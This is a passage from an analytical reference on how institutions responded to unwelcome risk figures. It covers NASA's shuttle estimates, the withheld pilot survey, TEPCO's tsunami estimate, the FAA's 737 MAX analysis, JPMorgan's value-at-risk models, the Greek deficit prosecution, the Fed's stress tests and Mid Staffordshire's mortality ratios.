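Silveira's testimony suggests an answer to Feynman's question about what the sentence meant. He called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective" and said that NASA had built the boosters to that level. An objective isn't evidence that anyone has met it. Jones quotes a retired NASA official who recalled that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what they thought acceptable, without verifying the assessment.

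Feynman found a similar spread of opinion about the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines. NASA management estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman also made a rough calculation. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems that engineers knew about but had not yet solved.

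Feynman also described how NASA's rules for these engines had loosened. The original rule certified an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Finally it counted only broken blades as failures, although the FAA, whose practice the original rule followed, also counted cracked ones. By the new definition no engine had ever failed. *Challenger* was due to fly an engine very close to the time limit. The loosening looks like gaming, though Feynman allowed that the new rule might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. He objected that nobody knew this well enough.

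Feynman thought the testing of the shuttle's software was of the highest quality. An independent group tried to break each new program, as a hostile customer might, and treated any error it found as very serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests to save money. The programmers worked for the same agency, under the same political pressure, as the people who certified the boosters, but they had testers whose job was to find faults before a flight, when faults were still easier to admit.

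### What 135 flights showed

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If $p$ is the chance of losing the vehicle on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

$$1-(1-p)^{135}-135\,p\,(1-p)^{134}$$

This comes to about 39% if $p$ is 1 in 100, the engineers' estimate, and roughly one in a million if $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. A reader would have to have been extremely confident in the managers' figure beforehand to still believe it.

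The result depends on which risk the figure was for. Feynman reports 1 in 100,000 as management's estimate for losing the whole vehicle, and the calculation is a fair test of that claim. Jones reports the same number for a booster failure, which caused only the first of the losses. At 1 in 100,000 a flight, the chance of at least one booster failure in 135 flights is about 1 in 740, so the estimate is still very hard to defend, though less so than if it covered the whole vehicle.

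Nobody could have made this argument before *Challenger*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss by then. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers' estimate was right and nearly 100% if the managers' was, so the flights slightly favoured the managers' estimate, by about 1.3 to 1. Anyone who wanted better evidence had to use the record of other rockets, which NASA had declared irrelevant, or study the damage on shuttle flights that had returned safely.

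The engineers may also have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, drew on 30 years of operation to estimate how the risk had changed from flight to flight. According to a press report reproduced on the website collectSPACE, the study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*. At those odds, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster. NASA may have been that lucky, but a retrospective model may also overstate dangers that NASA recognised only later.

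The damage on earlier flights did contain useful information. The National Academies appendix took the data from the 23 flights before *Challenger* for which it had records and estimated how the chance $p$ that hot gas would erode the main O-ring in a joint varied with the temperature $t$ in degrees Fahrenheit:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=8.3-0.17\,t$$

At 65 degrees this gives a chance of about 6%. At 31 degrees, the temperature predicted for *Challenger*'s joints, it gives 95%, but with a 90% confidence interval from 50% to 100%, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. The chance that gas would also leak past the eroded ring was about 28% for each of the six joints. Each joint also had a second ring, and there was too little data to determine how likely that was to fail. The committee offered the calculation only as an illustration, and it already knew which part to examine, but NASA had all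 the information the calculation needed.

### How far the records establish NASA's motive

NASA's objections do badly on two of the tests from the start of this reference. NASA gave up Apollo's estimates after seeing an alarming result, and the shuttle study found the boosters' failure rate and then replaced it. NASA also scrutinised bad news much harder than good news, faulting estimates based on thousands of launches while accepting one with no calculation behind it.

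It is less clear whether NASA checked if the danger was real. Its engineers examined the boosters after each flight, measured the erosion and cut O-rings to test how much damage they could take. A ring failed only when they cut it about three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. NASA had studied the danger but used the results to support a conclusion they didn't justify.

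The remaining test is whether people privately accepted what they denied in public. Many working engineers put the risk near 1 in 100, but no document in these accounts shows a senior manager doing so. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* concluded that NASA had rejected its engineers' judgement of the joint and "minimized" the problems in management briefings. That establishes what the briefings contained, but Vaughan read the same history as one of sincere mistakes. Feynman suggested that the managers gave their figure either to secure funding or because they really believed it, and he did not choose between the two explanations.

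The strongest evidence of motive is for Apollo, and it is a second-hand report of what one administrator feared. For the shuttle, people have had to infer the motive from the pattern of decisions. Even the Air Force's reviewers, who were closest to the events, wrote "apparently" when they blamed the sponsor.

### The withheld survey of pilots

In another dispute, NASA put in writing its motive for withholding survey results. Between 2001 and 2004, it paid for telephone interviews with about 24,000 airline pilots about how often they had experienced events such as near-collisions and bird strikes. The project, called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, was meant to detect trends that voluntary incident reports might miss. NASA refused to give the results to the Associated Press. In 2007, a senior official explained that releasing them could affect public confidence in the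 airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare.

Documentary evidence of resistance is rarely this clear. The official's reason was the effect of the numbers on the companies they might embarrass, and it would have applied even if every number was right. But NASA neither owned nor regulated those companies, so it had little blame of its own to avoid. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the explanation before a House committee that October. He promised to release the data but cast doubt on their quality, and NASA published them on December 31 with details removed to protect the pilots' anonymity.

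Griffin's doubts proved well founded. A National Research Council committee reported in 2009 that the survey had serious weaknesses, including problems with its questions and implausible values among the answers, and advised against using the published data to estimate rates or trends. That same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the survey's design broadly appropriate but also found problems that complicated any analysis.

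The timing still counts against NASA, because it publicly criticized the survey after its refusal to release the results had caused an outcry. NASA also hadn't finished the analysis that might have shown whether flying was more dangerous than official figures suggested. The letter shows that somebody feared the results, but not that officials privately believed them. NASA withheld the survey for a bad reason, but the survey was also unfit for the use most people wanted to make of it, so an institution's resistance to a measurement doesn't show whether the measurement is sound.

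### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO had a subsidiary calculate the height of the tsunami that such an earthquake would produce at the plant. The result was up to 15.7 metres, while the company had been using a figure of less than 6 metres.

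That July Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to delay work on defences and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumption behind the estimate. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO argued in its defence that the government body's warning lacked firm evidence, that the civil engineers' established method did not assume such an earthquake off Fukushima, and that the 2008 figure was only a trial calculation. Seismologists did disagree about the warning. The 2011 earthquake was also much larger than the one in the calculation, and its tsunami struck the site from a different direction, so it was partly a coincidence that the estimated height was close to the actual one.

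TEPCO does poorly on the timing test. It had adopted the lower figure without this kind of delay, but sought further study when the new figure implied expensive work. It does somewhat better on checking the danger, since it commissioned the calculation itself, referred the question to outside experts and looked along the coast for sediment left by older tsunamis. However, it left the plant without interim protection while the experts deliberated, even though watertight doors would have cost far less than a sea wall.

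An internal paper prepared for a meeting at the plant in September 2008 described tsunami countermeasures as unavoidable, and the organisers collected the copies afterwards. In October 2012 a reform task force within TEPCO admitted that the company had worried that new safety measures would alarm local people, strengthen lawsuits and lead to demands for a shutdown. That admission documents a fear of accountability, but the fear concerned measures against severe accidents in general, and its connection to Muto's decision about the tsunami is an inference.

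Japan's courts disagreed about whether the executives should have acted on the estimate. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the government's warning credible enough to require action, and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder suit. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the disaster with enough certainty to justify stopping the plant. The criminal courts had already acquitted Muto and another executive of professional negligence on similar grounds, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025.

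In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that even if the regulator had ordered a sea wall designed for the estimated tsunami, the real one would probably have got past it. So a court can accept that a measurement was credible and still find nobody responsible, because liability also depends on whether acting on the measurement would have prevented the harm.

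### The estimate of future 737 MAX crashes

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX, if left uncorrected, could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes. It didn't dispute this figure, as NASA and TEPCO had disputed theirs, but it kept the aircraft flying while Boeing prepared new software. It argued that its November directive, which told pilots how to respond to the fault, was a reasonable interim measure.

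The figure of 15 crashes is less damning than it looks because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over their whole service lives. Assuming an average life of 30 years, that implies about one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, so the implied chance of a crash in the three months after the analysis was only about 1%. An official who believed the estimate might have thought a wait of a few months was tolerable, although 1% is high by the standards of passenger aviation.

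The analysis had a weak assumption about pilots. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that uncovered the analysis, said it assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. By December, two crews had encountered the fault, on successive flights of the same aircraft. One recovered with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the other crashed. These results were discouraging, but they weren't a fair test of the assumption because neither crew had seen the directive.

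The tests for judging an objection hardly apply here, because the FAA raised none. It had measured the danger on its own initiative, which counts in its favour. As far as the published record shows, it did little to scrutinise the reassuring assumption about pilots. The strongest sign of resistance is its public statement of 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, when many other countries had already grounded the aircraft. The FAA's acting head said that its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. By then the agency had had its own estimate of the danger for three months. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

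FAA officials may have been concealing a danger that they understood, but they may instead have accepted the risk estimate and trusted it too much. The second crash came within five months of the first, so even the estimate that later embarrassed the FAA was probably many times too low.

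## Inquiry and court records from finance

A safety engineer may estimate the chance of a disaster once in several years, but a large bank recalculates its risks every day. Its records therefore show how each figure moved, what staff said about it at the time, and whether the bank's positions or its method had changed. They also show how much the bank gained from a lower figure, because regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

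The fullest record concerns JPMorgan Chase, which lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of companies. Bruno Iksil, a trader in its London office, held positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the bank's emails and recorded phone calls, published a 300-page report and held a hearing in March 2013. Its chairman, Carl Levin, then summarised the evidence about risk models in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Levin was arguing for stricter rules, so he had a reason to present the bank's modelling unfavourably, but much of his evidence comes from the bank's own documents.

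### What value-at-risk measures

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. At 95% confidence it is the figure for which

$$\Pr(L > \text{VaR}_{95}) = 0.05$$

where $L$ is the loss in one day of ordinary trading. Suppose a bank works out what its present portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. If the portfolio would have lost more than $10 million on exactly five of them, its VaR is about $10 million. Those five losses might have been $11 million each or $500 million each, and the VaR would be the same. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, written after JPMorgan first disclosed its losses, makes this complaint, and adds that VaR ignores how hard it may be to sell a position and assumes that the future will resemble the past.

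JPMorgan set limits on VaR. Iksil worked for its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. At the start of 2012, the office's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. A breach required managers to cut the risk or approve an exception.

### What a lower number was worth

Regulators require a bank to hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier positions count for more. If the required proportion were 10%, a bank that cut its risk-weighted assets by $10 billion would free $1 billion of capital to lend or return to shareholders. For trading positions, the total depended on the bank's own models, including VaR.

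In late 2011 JPMorgan's senior managers told the Chief Investment Office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained to staff that the bank wanted regulators to accept a capital plan with a larger share buyback. The obvious way to comply was to sell, but the traders estimated that selling 35% of the portfolio would cut risk-weighted assets by $10 billion and cost slightly more than $500 million.

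Changing the models was much cheaper than changing the positions. In December, Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the office's credit trading, proposed getting about $7 billion of the reduction by changing three models and only $2 billion by changing the positions. A presentation the next month put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under the office's own. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who supplied the lower figure, later told the Subcommittee that he had thought it "not realistic", because it was far from clear that the bank would adopt his changes.

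The traders also bought positions they expected to offset the portfolio's existing bets. *JP Morgan and the CRM*, Watt's account based on interviews with ten traders, risk managers and analysts, describes how the new capital rules allowed traders to reduce risk-weighted assets while taking on more risk. According to Levin, the plan failed even to save capital, and managers grew dismayed as they tracked the total. Whether or not the plan saved capital, staff were choosing trades partly for their effect on a formula. The face value of the portfolio rose from about $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

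### The January breach and the new model

Martin-Artajo had asked Hagan for a new VaR model in the early summer of 2011 to get lower results. The model was not yet in use in January 2012, when the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four consecutive days. The bank temporarily raised the overall limit to $140 million while staff hurried the new model through approval. According to an email of 20 January, the new model was expected to reduce the portfolio's VaR by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model despite unanswered questions about how it worked.

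The new model cut the portfolio's measured risk by 50% on the day it took effect, which ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything. They then bought billions of dollars of further positions, which would have breached both limits under the old model.

The new model contained errors. Staff entered trading data by hand in spreadsheets, and the bank's task force reported in January 2013 that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct formula would give $10/105$, about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give $10/210$, about 4.8%. The mistake halved the apparent volatility. In May 2012 the bank withdrew the model, went back to the old one and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

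Self-interest could have mattered even if nobody planted the error. If the error had doubled the measured risk, the breach would have got worse and the traders would surely have searched the spreadsheet for the cause. Instead, the model showed roughly the reduction that people had been told to expect.

### The case against the old model

JPMorgan later explained that it had developed the new model to comply with Basel 2.5, a new set of international capital rules, and that staff had considered the old model too conservative. The reason Hagan gave the Subcommittee was that losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about five days in 100, but the bank's losses had not exceeded the figure once in the previous year.

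This is a better argument than it may sound. If the model was right and each day was independent, the chance of getting through 250 trading days without a single excess was

$$0.95^{250} \approx 0.000003$$

Large losses tend to come in clusters, so the true chance was higher, but the old model probably overstated the risk of an ordinary day in 2011. That objection to the model would hold regardless of who benefited from it, and the bank's later conduct gives it some support. In September 2012, while regulators were watching, JPMorgan introduced a third VaR model that lowered the results by about 20%, and the Subcommittee did not investigate why.

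But Hagan's argument does not justify using the new model in 2012, because the portfolio had changed. The Subcommittee compared the two models and found that the old one was much more accurate. On its worst days the portfolio lost $415 million and $570 million, more than three times even the restated average VaR. The old model could still have been too cautious for the 2011 portfolio, even though the new one badly understated the risk in 2012.

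The tests from the start of this reference give a mixed result. The investment office asked for a new model months before the breach, so it did not invent its complaint to escape the limit, but it rushed the approval because of the breach. It also scrutinised the high figure harder than the low one. But the bank seems to have been careless about models in general. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had disapproved, and that the investment office had used one model for years without the required approval. Weak controls make it easier for staff to choose a convenient model, but they also obscure the motive behind any one lapse.

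### The $6.3 billion projection

Basel 2.5 also introduced the Comprehensive Risk Measure, or CRM. JPMorgan's head of quantitative research, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, described it to the Subcommittee as the most a portfolio could lose in a year, at 99% confidence. At the end of February 2012, his analysts calculated a CRM of $6.3 billion for the investment office, an increase of more than 300% in under seven weeks, according to Levin.

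Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, dismissed the result as "garbage". Venkatakrishnan replied that the increase came from $33 billion of credit derivatives the office had added over the same seven weeks. Martin-Artajo then proposed changing the CRM as the office had already changed VaR, and Hagan began work on a revised version.

Hagan also suggested sorting the positions between two trading books, each with its own capital formula, to produce the lowest total capital requirement. He did not consider this an abuse, because he thought the rules were so arbitrary that a bank might as well find the best result they allowed. Several colleagues rebuked him for putting the idea in an email, but analysts then helped him carry it out. The bank allowed an initial sort of this kind, after which each position had to stay in its book. The sorting was gaming, because it changed the capital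 calculation without changing any trades. The rebukes suggest that his colleagues knew the email would look bad to an outsider, but not that they believed the portfolio was dangerous.

The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion. Weiland testified that the projection had been accurate, and Levin called it the best example of a model that correctly predicted a loss. But the match was partly luck. The projection described the portfolio in February, before the traders made some of their largest trades in the second half of March. It also described a worst case in stressed markets, whereas Levin notes that credit conditions in 2012 were relatively benign. When a portfolio loses its supposed one-in-100 worst case in a fairly calm year, the model may well have understated the risk.

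Much of the loss probably came from a risk that the CRM captured poorly. The bank held so much of a small market that it could not sell without driving prices against itself, and rivals who knew its positions could trade against it. But the CRM correctly showed that the danger had grown very fast because the portfolio had, which was what mattered for a decision in early March. Weiland could act on that without believing the CRM's exact figure, but he needed to check whether the traders had really added $33 billion of positions.

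Breaches of the other limits were similar warnings. The Subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. That count probably includes many repeats, because a portfolio that stays over a limit breaches it again every day. Still, by April one measure of the portfolio's sensitivity to credit prices was more than 1,000% over its limit. Managers responded by raising limits, questioning the measures or doing nothing.

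There is some evidence of private doubt. In late January, a month before Weiland dismissed the CRM, Iksil wrote that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". But Weiland may not have shared that worry, and he may have meant what he said. The courts have not settled the matter either. The bank paid about $920 million to four regulators in 2013 and admitted breaking US securities law. Prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and a junior trader, Julien Grout, with hiding losses by overvaluing positions, which both men denied. The prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer trusted Iksil as a witness.

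JPMorgan's records show a motive more plainly than NASA's do, because staff wrote that they wanted lower risk figures. Their main aim was to save capital and avoid a costly sale, rather than to escape blame for a harm that had already happened. Records from one bank also cannot show how common this was. Economists have studied that question by comparing many banks' reported risks with their losses.

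### The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

JPMorgan could change its value-at-risk (VaR) figure because it owned the model. An institution that does not control a risk figure has to persuade, discredit or remove the person who does. Some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis present the treatment of Armando Falcon as an example. He directed the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that the US government had chartered to support the mortgage market.

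On 4 February 2003 Armando Falcon, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, released a study of how trouble at either company could spread through the financial system. *Systemic Risk* (Seiler 2003) had found no detailed analysis of the question in existing research. According to a 2008 New York Times report, the White House tried to remove Falcon the day the study came out. It nominated Mark Brickell, a former JPMorgan derivatives executive, to replace him.

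OFHEO's *Systemic Risk* (2003) was much less alarming than this history suggests. Its executive summary describes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as financially strong and calls the possibility of either failing "remote". The study explored what would happen if one defaulted, including a possible freeze in credit markets, but it did not predict a default. The regulator was, if anything, too reassuring, since the government took control of both companies in September 2008 and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

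The timing is also weak evidence of retaliation. Choosing a nominee takes time, so the White House had probably decided to replace Falcon before the study appeared, although officials may have known what was in it. President Clinton had appointed Falcon, so a Republican administration had an ordinary reason to want its own regulator. Freddie Mac's January announcement that it would have to restate its earnings probably does not explain the move, because the affair became a scandal only in June, when the company ousted its top executives. Falcon's reputation also reached its low point then, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *White House Not Rushing to Replace Falcon*.

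Falcon wrote in OFHEO's annual report for 2003 that it would be his last as director, but the scandal that had damaged him then helped him stay. National Mortgage News' *Key Dem Wants Falcon to Stay* reports that Paul Sarbanes, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted him to finish investigating Freddie Mac before leaving. Brickell later withdrew, and sources told American Banker that they did not expect another nomination that year. Lawmakers had earlier blamed Falcon for missing the problem, but by then he was winning praise for the investigation. He left in 2005.

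The evidence of an attack on the regulator is stronger for the following year, when OFHEO was examining Fannie Mae's accounts. OFHEO reported in 2006 that the company's senior managers had directed lobbyists to seek a cut in the agency's funding until it had a new director, and to get members of Congress to request an investigation of it. OFHEO was describing its own treatment, so it was not a neutral source. But if its account is right, Fannie Mae's managers were trying to remove the agency's director while it was examining them, which is much harder to explain as ordinary politics than Brickell's nomination.

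### The prosecution of Greece's chief statistician

Andreas Georgiou, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, took charge of Greece's statistical agency in August 2010. Greece had just received its first international bailout, after admitting that its official figures had greatly understated the government's deficit. That November, his agency put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the figure without reservation, though it had often refused to do so for earlier Greek data.

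Critics in Greece, including a former member of the agency's board, accused Georgiou of exaggerating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors brought criminal charges in 2013, and some of his accusers put the damage to the country at €171 billion. One dispute was over whether he should have counted the debts and losses of certain public companies as the government's. Statisticians can reasonably disagree about what counts as part of government, so the criticism might have been sound.

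The order of events makes the larger accusation hard to believe, however:

| Date | Greek deficit for 2009, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7% (official forecast) |
| October 2009 | 12.5% |
| April 2010 | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | 15.4% (Georgiou's first figure) |

The estimate of Greece's deficit had already risen by 9.9 percentage points before Georgiou arrived, and he added another 1.8. European governments and the International Monetary Fund agreed to the first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took the job. Even if every disputed item was wrong, the deficit would still have been more than four times the European Union's limit of 3%.

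Eurostat also checked the work and repeatedly defended it as reliable. Its support is unusually good evidence because it had criticised Greek statistics when they were too low, so it was not simply taking the agency's side. Eurostat did have its own interest in showing that the problem was over, because it had been embarrassed by accepting earlier Greek data. But it had the expertise to judge the method and applied the same accounting rules to other countries.

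Greek courts several times dropped the charge that Georgiou had inflated the deficit, but prosecutors had the case reopened. He was eventually cleared, but in 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the deficit figure to Eurostat without first putting it to a vote of the agency's board. In his defence, he cited the European statistical code, which gives the head of a national agency sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2018 Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction, which did not depend on any error in the figure.

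In a separate civil case, a former head of Greece's national accounts sued Georgiou for publicly defending the new figures and criticising the old ones. The courts found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", an offence in Greek law that can apply to a true statement if it damages someone's reputation. A statistician who corrects a misleading figure almost inevitably implies that somebody produced it, so this rule makes the correction legally dangerous.

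The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial because its Supreme Court had not explained why it refused his request to refer a question of European law to the EU's Court of Justice. The human rights court said that reopening the case would be the most appropriate remedy if he requested it. It did not overturn his conviction or assess the deficit figure.

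The state pursued the man who had reported the larger deficit, and continued for years after its own judges had found no case against him. The people responsible for the much larger earlier errors apparently faced nothing comparable. Both choices are hard to explain by a concern for accurate statistics. Still, investigating a claim that an official had falsified the national accounts was reasonable in itself, and the records do not show that prosecutors privately believed the figure was right.

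### The banks' lawsuit over stress tests

In each case so far, a critic who wanted to judge the objection could look at the method. Large US banks have complained that they cannot do this with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which is the review that JPMorgan's managers had in mind when they asked for lower risk-weighted assets in 2011. Every year the Fed imagines a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling property prices, and uses its own models to project each bank's losses. Since 2020 the result has helped to set a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer:

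$$\text{buffer} = \max(2.5\%,\; \text{projected fall in capital ratio} + \text{four quarters of dividends})$$

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, the Fed's models project a fall of 3.5 percentage points in its capital ratio, and its dividends come to 0.5 points. It must hold a buffer of 4%, or $40 billion. If a different but equally defensible model projected a fall of 2.5 points, the buffer would be 3%, and the bank would need $10 billion less. Unless the bank can examine the model, it cannot tell whether the extra $10 billion reflects its own risks or a weakness in the model.

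On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the models and scenarios in the Fed's stress tests in effect set binding rules, and that US administrative law therefore required the Fed to publish them and invite comments. They did not ask the court to abolish the tests. The Fed had announced the day before that it would seek comment on changes like those the groups wanted, and the groups said they were suing to preserve their legal rights.

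The banks wanted lower requirements, but their demand for openness is still sound because anyone can use a published model, including a critic who thinks the requirements are too low. Outside scrutiny had also found at least one problem. In August 2024 Goldman Sachs appealed against its buffer, and the Fed reduced it from 6.4% to 6.2% after considering further information from the bank. Legal fairness is a separate and strong argument for openness. If the government can use a number to require a company to raise billions of dollars, the company should be able to see how officials calculated it.

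The Fed had reasons to keep some details secret. A bank that knows the exact model can shift into assets whose risk the model underestimates, much as the JPMorgan staff sorted positions between trading books. If all banks do this, they will also end up with similar holdings and may fail together. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of bank supervision, opposed the disclosure plan partly because he thought it would make the tests easier to game and slower to adapt.

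OFHEO's experience gives some support to Barr's second concern. The agency set out its capital test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in a detailed public regulation. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that OFHEO never updated the mortgage model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The test therefore greatly underestimated losses in the housing crash. Publication did not make the model wrong, and OFHEO could have updated it. But an agency that must hold a public consultation before every change has a reason to delay, and the companies it regulates can oppose each change.

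The Fed has since moved most of the way towards the banks' position. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, so that the buffers would change less from year to year. In October it published its models for comment and proposed consulting on the scenarios each year before using them. In February 2026 it kept the existing buffers in place until 2027, to consider criticism of the models before using them to set new requirements.

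Averaging is the easiest of these changes to defend statistically if much of the yearly movement is noise, but a bank whose risks have doubled will show only half the effect in the first year. On gaming, the Fed proposed in October to test banks on their holdings at the end of September instead of the end of December. Banks would then have fixed the tested portfolios before seeing that year's proposed scenario, though they would still know the models well in advance.

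## Inquiry and court records from public health

English hospital managers had much the same complaint as the American banks. In 2007 a private company, Dr Foster, published a mortality figure for each hospital using a formula it would not fully disclose. Managers whose hospitals did badly blamed the formula, with some justification. But at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the West Midlands, patients were getting very poor care while managers and officials argued over the statistics.

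A public inquiry into the trust published its report in 2013. The chapter *Mortality statistics* draws on minutes, letters and emails from the trust, its supervisors and the people who produced the figures. The inquiry asked what the people in charge had done about the possibility that patients were in danger, and declined to decide which statisticians were right.

### How the mortality ratio works

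Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, developed the hospital standardised mortality ratio. It compares the deaths in a hospital with the number that would be usual for patients like those it treats:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times 100$$

Analysts use national records to estimate each patient's chance of dying, given diagnosis, age, other illnesses, type of admission and a few other facts. The sum of these chances is the hospital's expected number of deaths. The ratio is actual deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by 100, so a hospital at the national average scores 100. It covers 56 groups of diagnoses, which account for about 80% of hospital deaths.

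Suppose 500 patients die in a hospital where the formula predicts 400 deaths. The hospital's ratio, actual deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, is 125. Its coders, the staff who turn medical notes into data, then record 100 of the patients as receiving palliative care, which is care for people whom doctors cannot cure. If the new code raises each of those patients' estimated chance of death from 10% to 90%, expected deaths rise by 80 to 480 and the ratio falls to 104, though the number of deaths and the treatment patients received haven't changed. The ratio alone can't show whether the new codes are accurate, which would make 104 the fairer figure, or inaccurate, which would make the change gaming.

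The ratio also does not measure avoidable deaths. One of Jarman's tables lists 9,885 deaths at Mid Staffordshire between 1996 and 2008, against 8,688 expected. Poor care did not necessarily cause the 1,197 additional deaths, because some patients may have been sicker than the formula could detect. The ratio can also hide avoidable deaths, because the average hospital has them too, and a hospital that scores 100 may have many. Jarman told the inquiry that only experts reading the case notes could identify such deaths, and the inquiry agreed.

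Officials had been uneasy about the ratio for years. In 1999 the health secretary refused to let Jarman publish it with the hospitals' names, but the government relented the next year after two journalists took up the issue. When Jarman and his colleague Paul Aylin published more results in 2004, cardiologists at a hospital with high mortality reported Aylin to the doctors' regulator, which rejected their complaint.

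### Mid Staffordshire's response

Dr Foster's guide of April 2007 gave Mid Staffordshire a mortality ratio of 127 for 2005/06, the fourth worst in the country. The trust had expected 114. Dr Foster had recalculated the national average and changed its method without telling hospitals how far their figures might move, and later apologised. One of its directors acknowledged that the new method could penalise a hospital with weak coding. Other versions of the calculation gave ratios from 116 to 126 for the same year, all well above 100.

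The trust therefore had good reason to check its coding, and it found faults. Its coders often recorded a symptom, such as fainting or abdominal pain, when they should have recorded a disease. The ratio for fainting was about 300. Staff reviewed nine of the 14 deaths in that group and changed the diagnosis in six. They also reviewed six of the 11 deaths under abdominal pain and changed the diagnosis in all six.

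But the reviewers checked only whether each patient had the right label, not whether each had received proper care. Correcting a label moves a death from one group to another without explaining why the patient died. As an analyst at the Healthcare Commission, then the hospital regulator, wrote in an email, "these patients are dying of something".

The trust also used a more favourable measure, the crude death rate, which is the share of all patients who died. A June 2007 paper for its board put this rate at 1.3% to 1.5%, against a national range of 1.5% to 3.0%, and concluded that there were "no obvious major underlying problems". The crude rate takes no account of how ill the patients were, so a hospital can lower it by admitting more people for minor procedures. Jarman thought the 1.3% should have been 1.9%. He also calculated that among emergency patients, who account for most hospital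 deaths, the trust's rate was 9% above the national average in one year and 30% above in the next.

Martin Yeates, the chief executive, then told the regional health authority that Dr Foster had confirmed the trust's mortality was at the low end nationally. Dr Foster had only supplied the crude figures Yeates asked for. The inquiry thought he had probably misunderstood the statistics and had not meant to mislead anyone.

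### The health authority's study

The West Midlands Strategic Health Authority supervised the region's hospitals, including six of the ten with the worst mortality ratios in England. Steve Allen, its director of performance, wrote on the day of publication that the implied 2,000 extra deaths a year were "shocking" at face value but hard to believe. He objected that Dr Foster kept part of its method secret as commercial property. His team also found that an unusually high share of the region's deaths occurred in hospital, and thought this might explain a quarter of the excess.

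These objections were sound. Dr Foster also had a conflict of interest, because it sold hospitals a service for monitoring their ratios and so stood to gain if managers feared the ratios. The inquiry found no sign that this had influenced what Dr Foster published.

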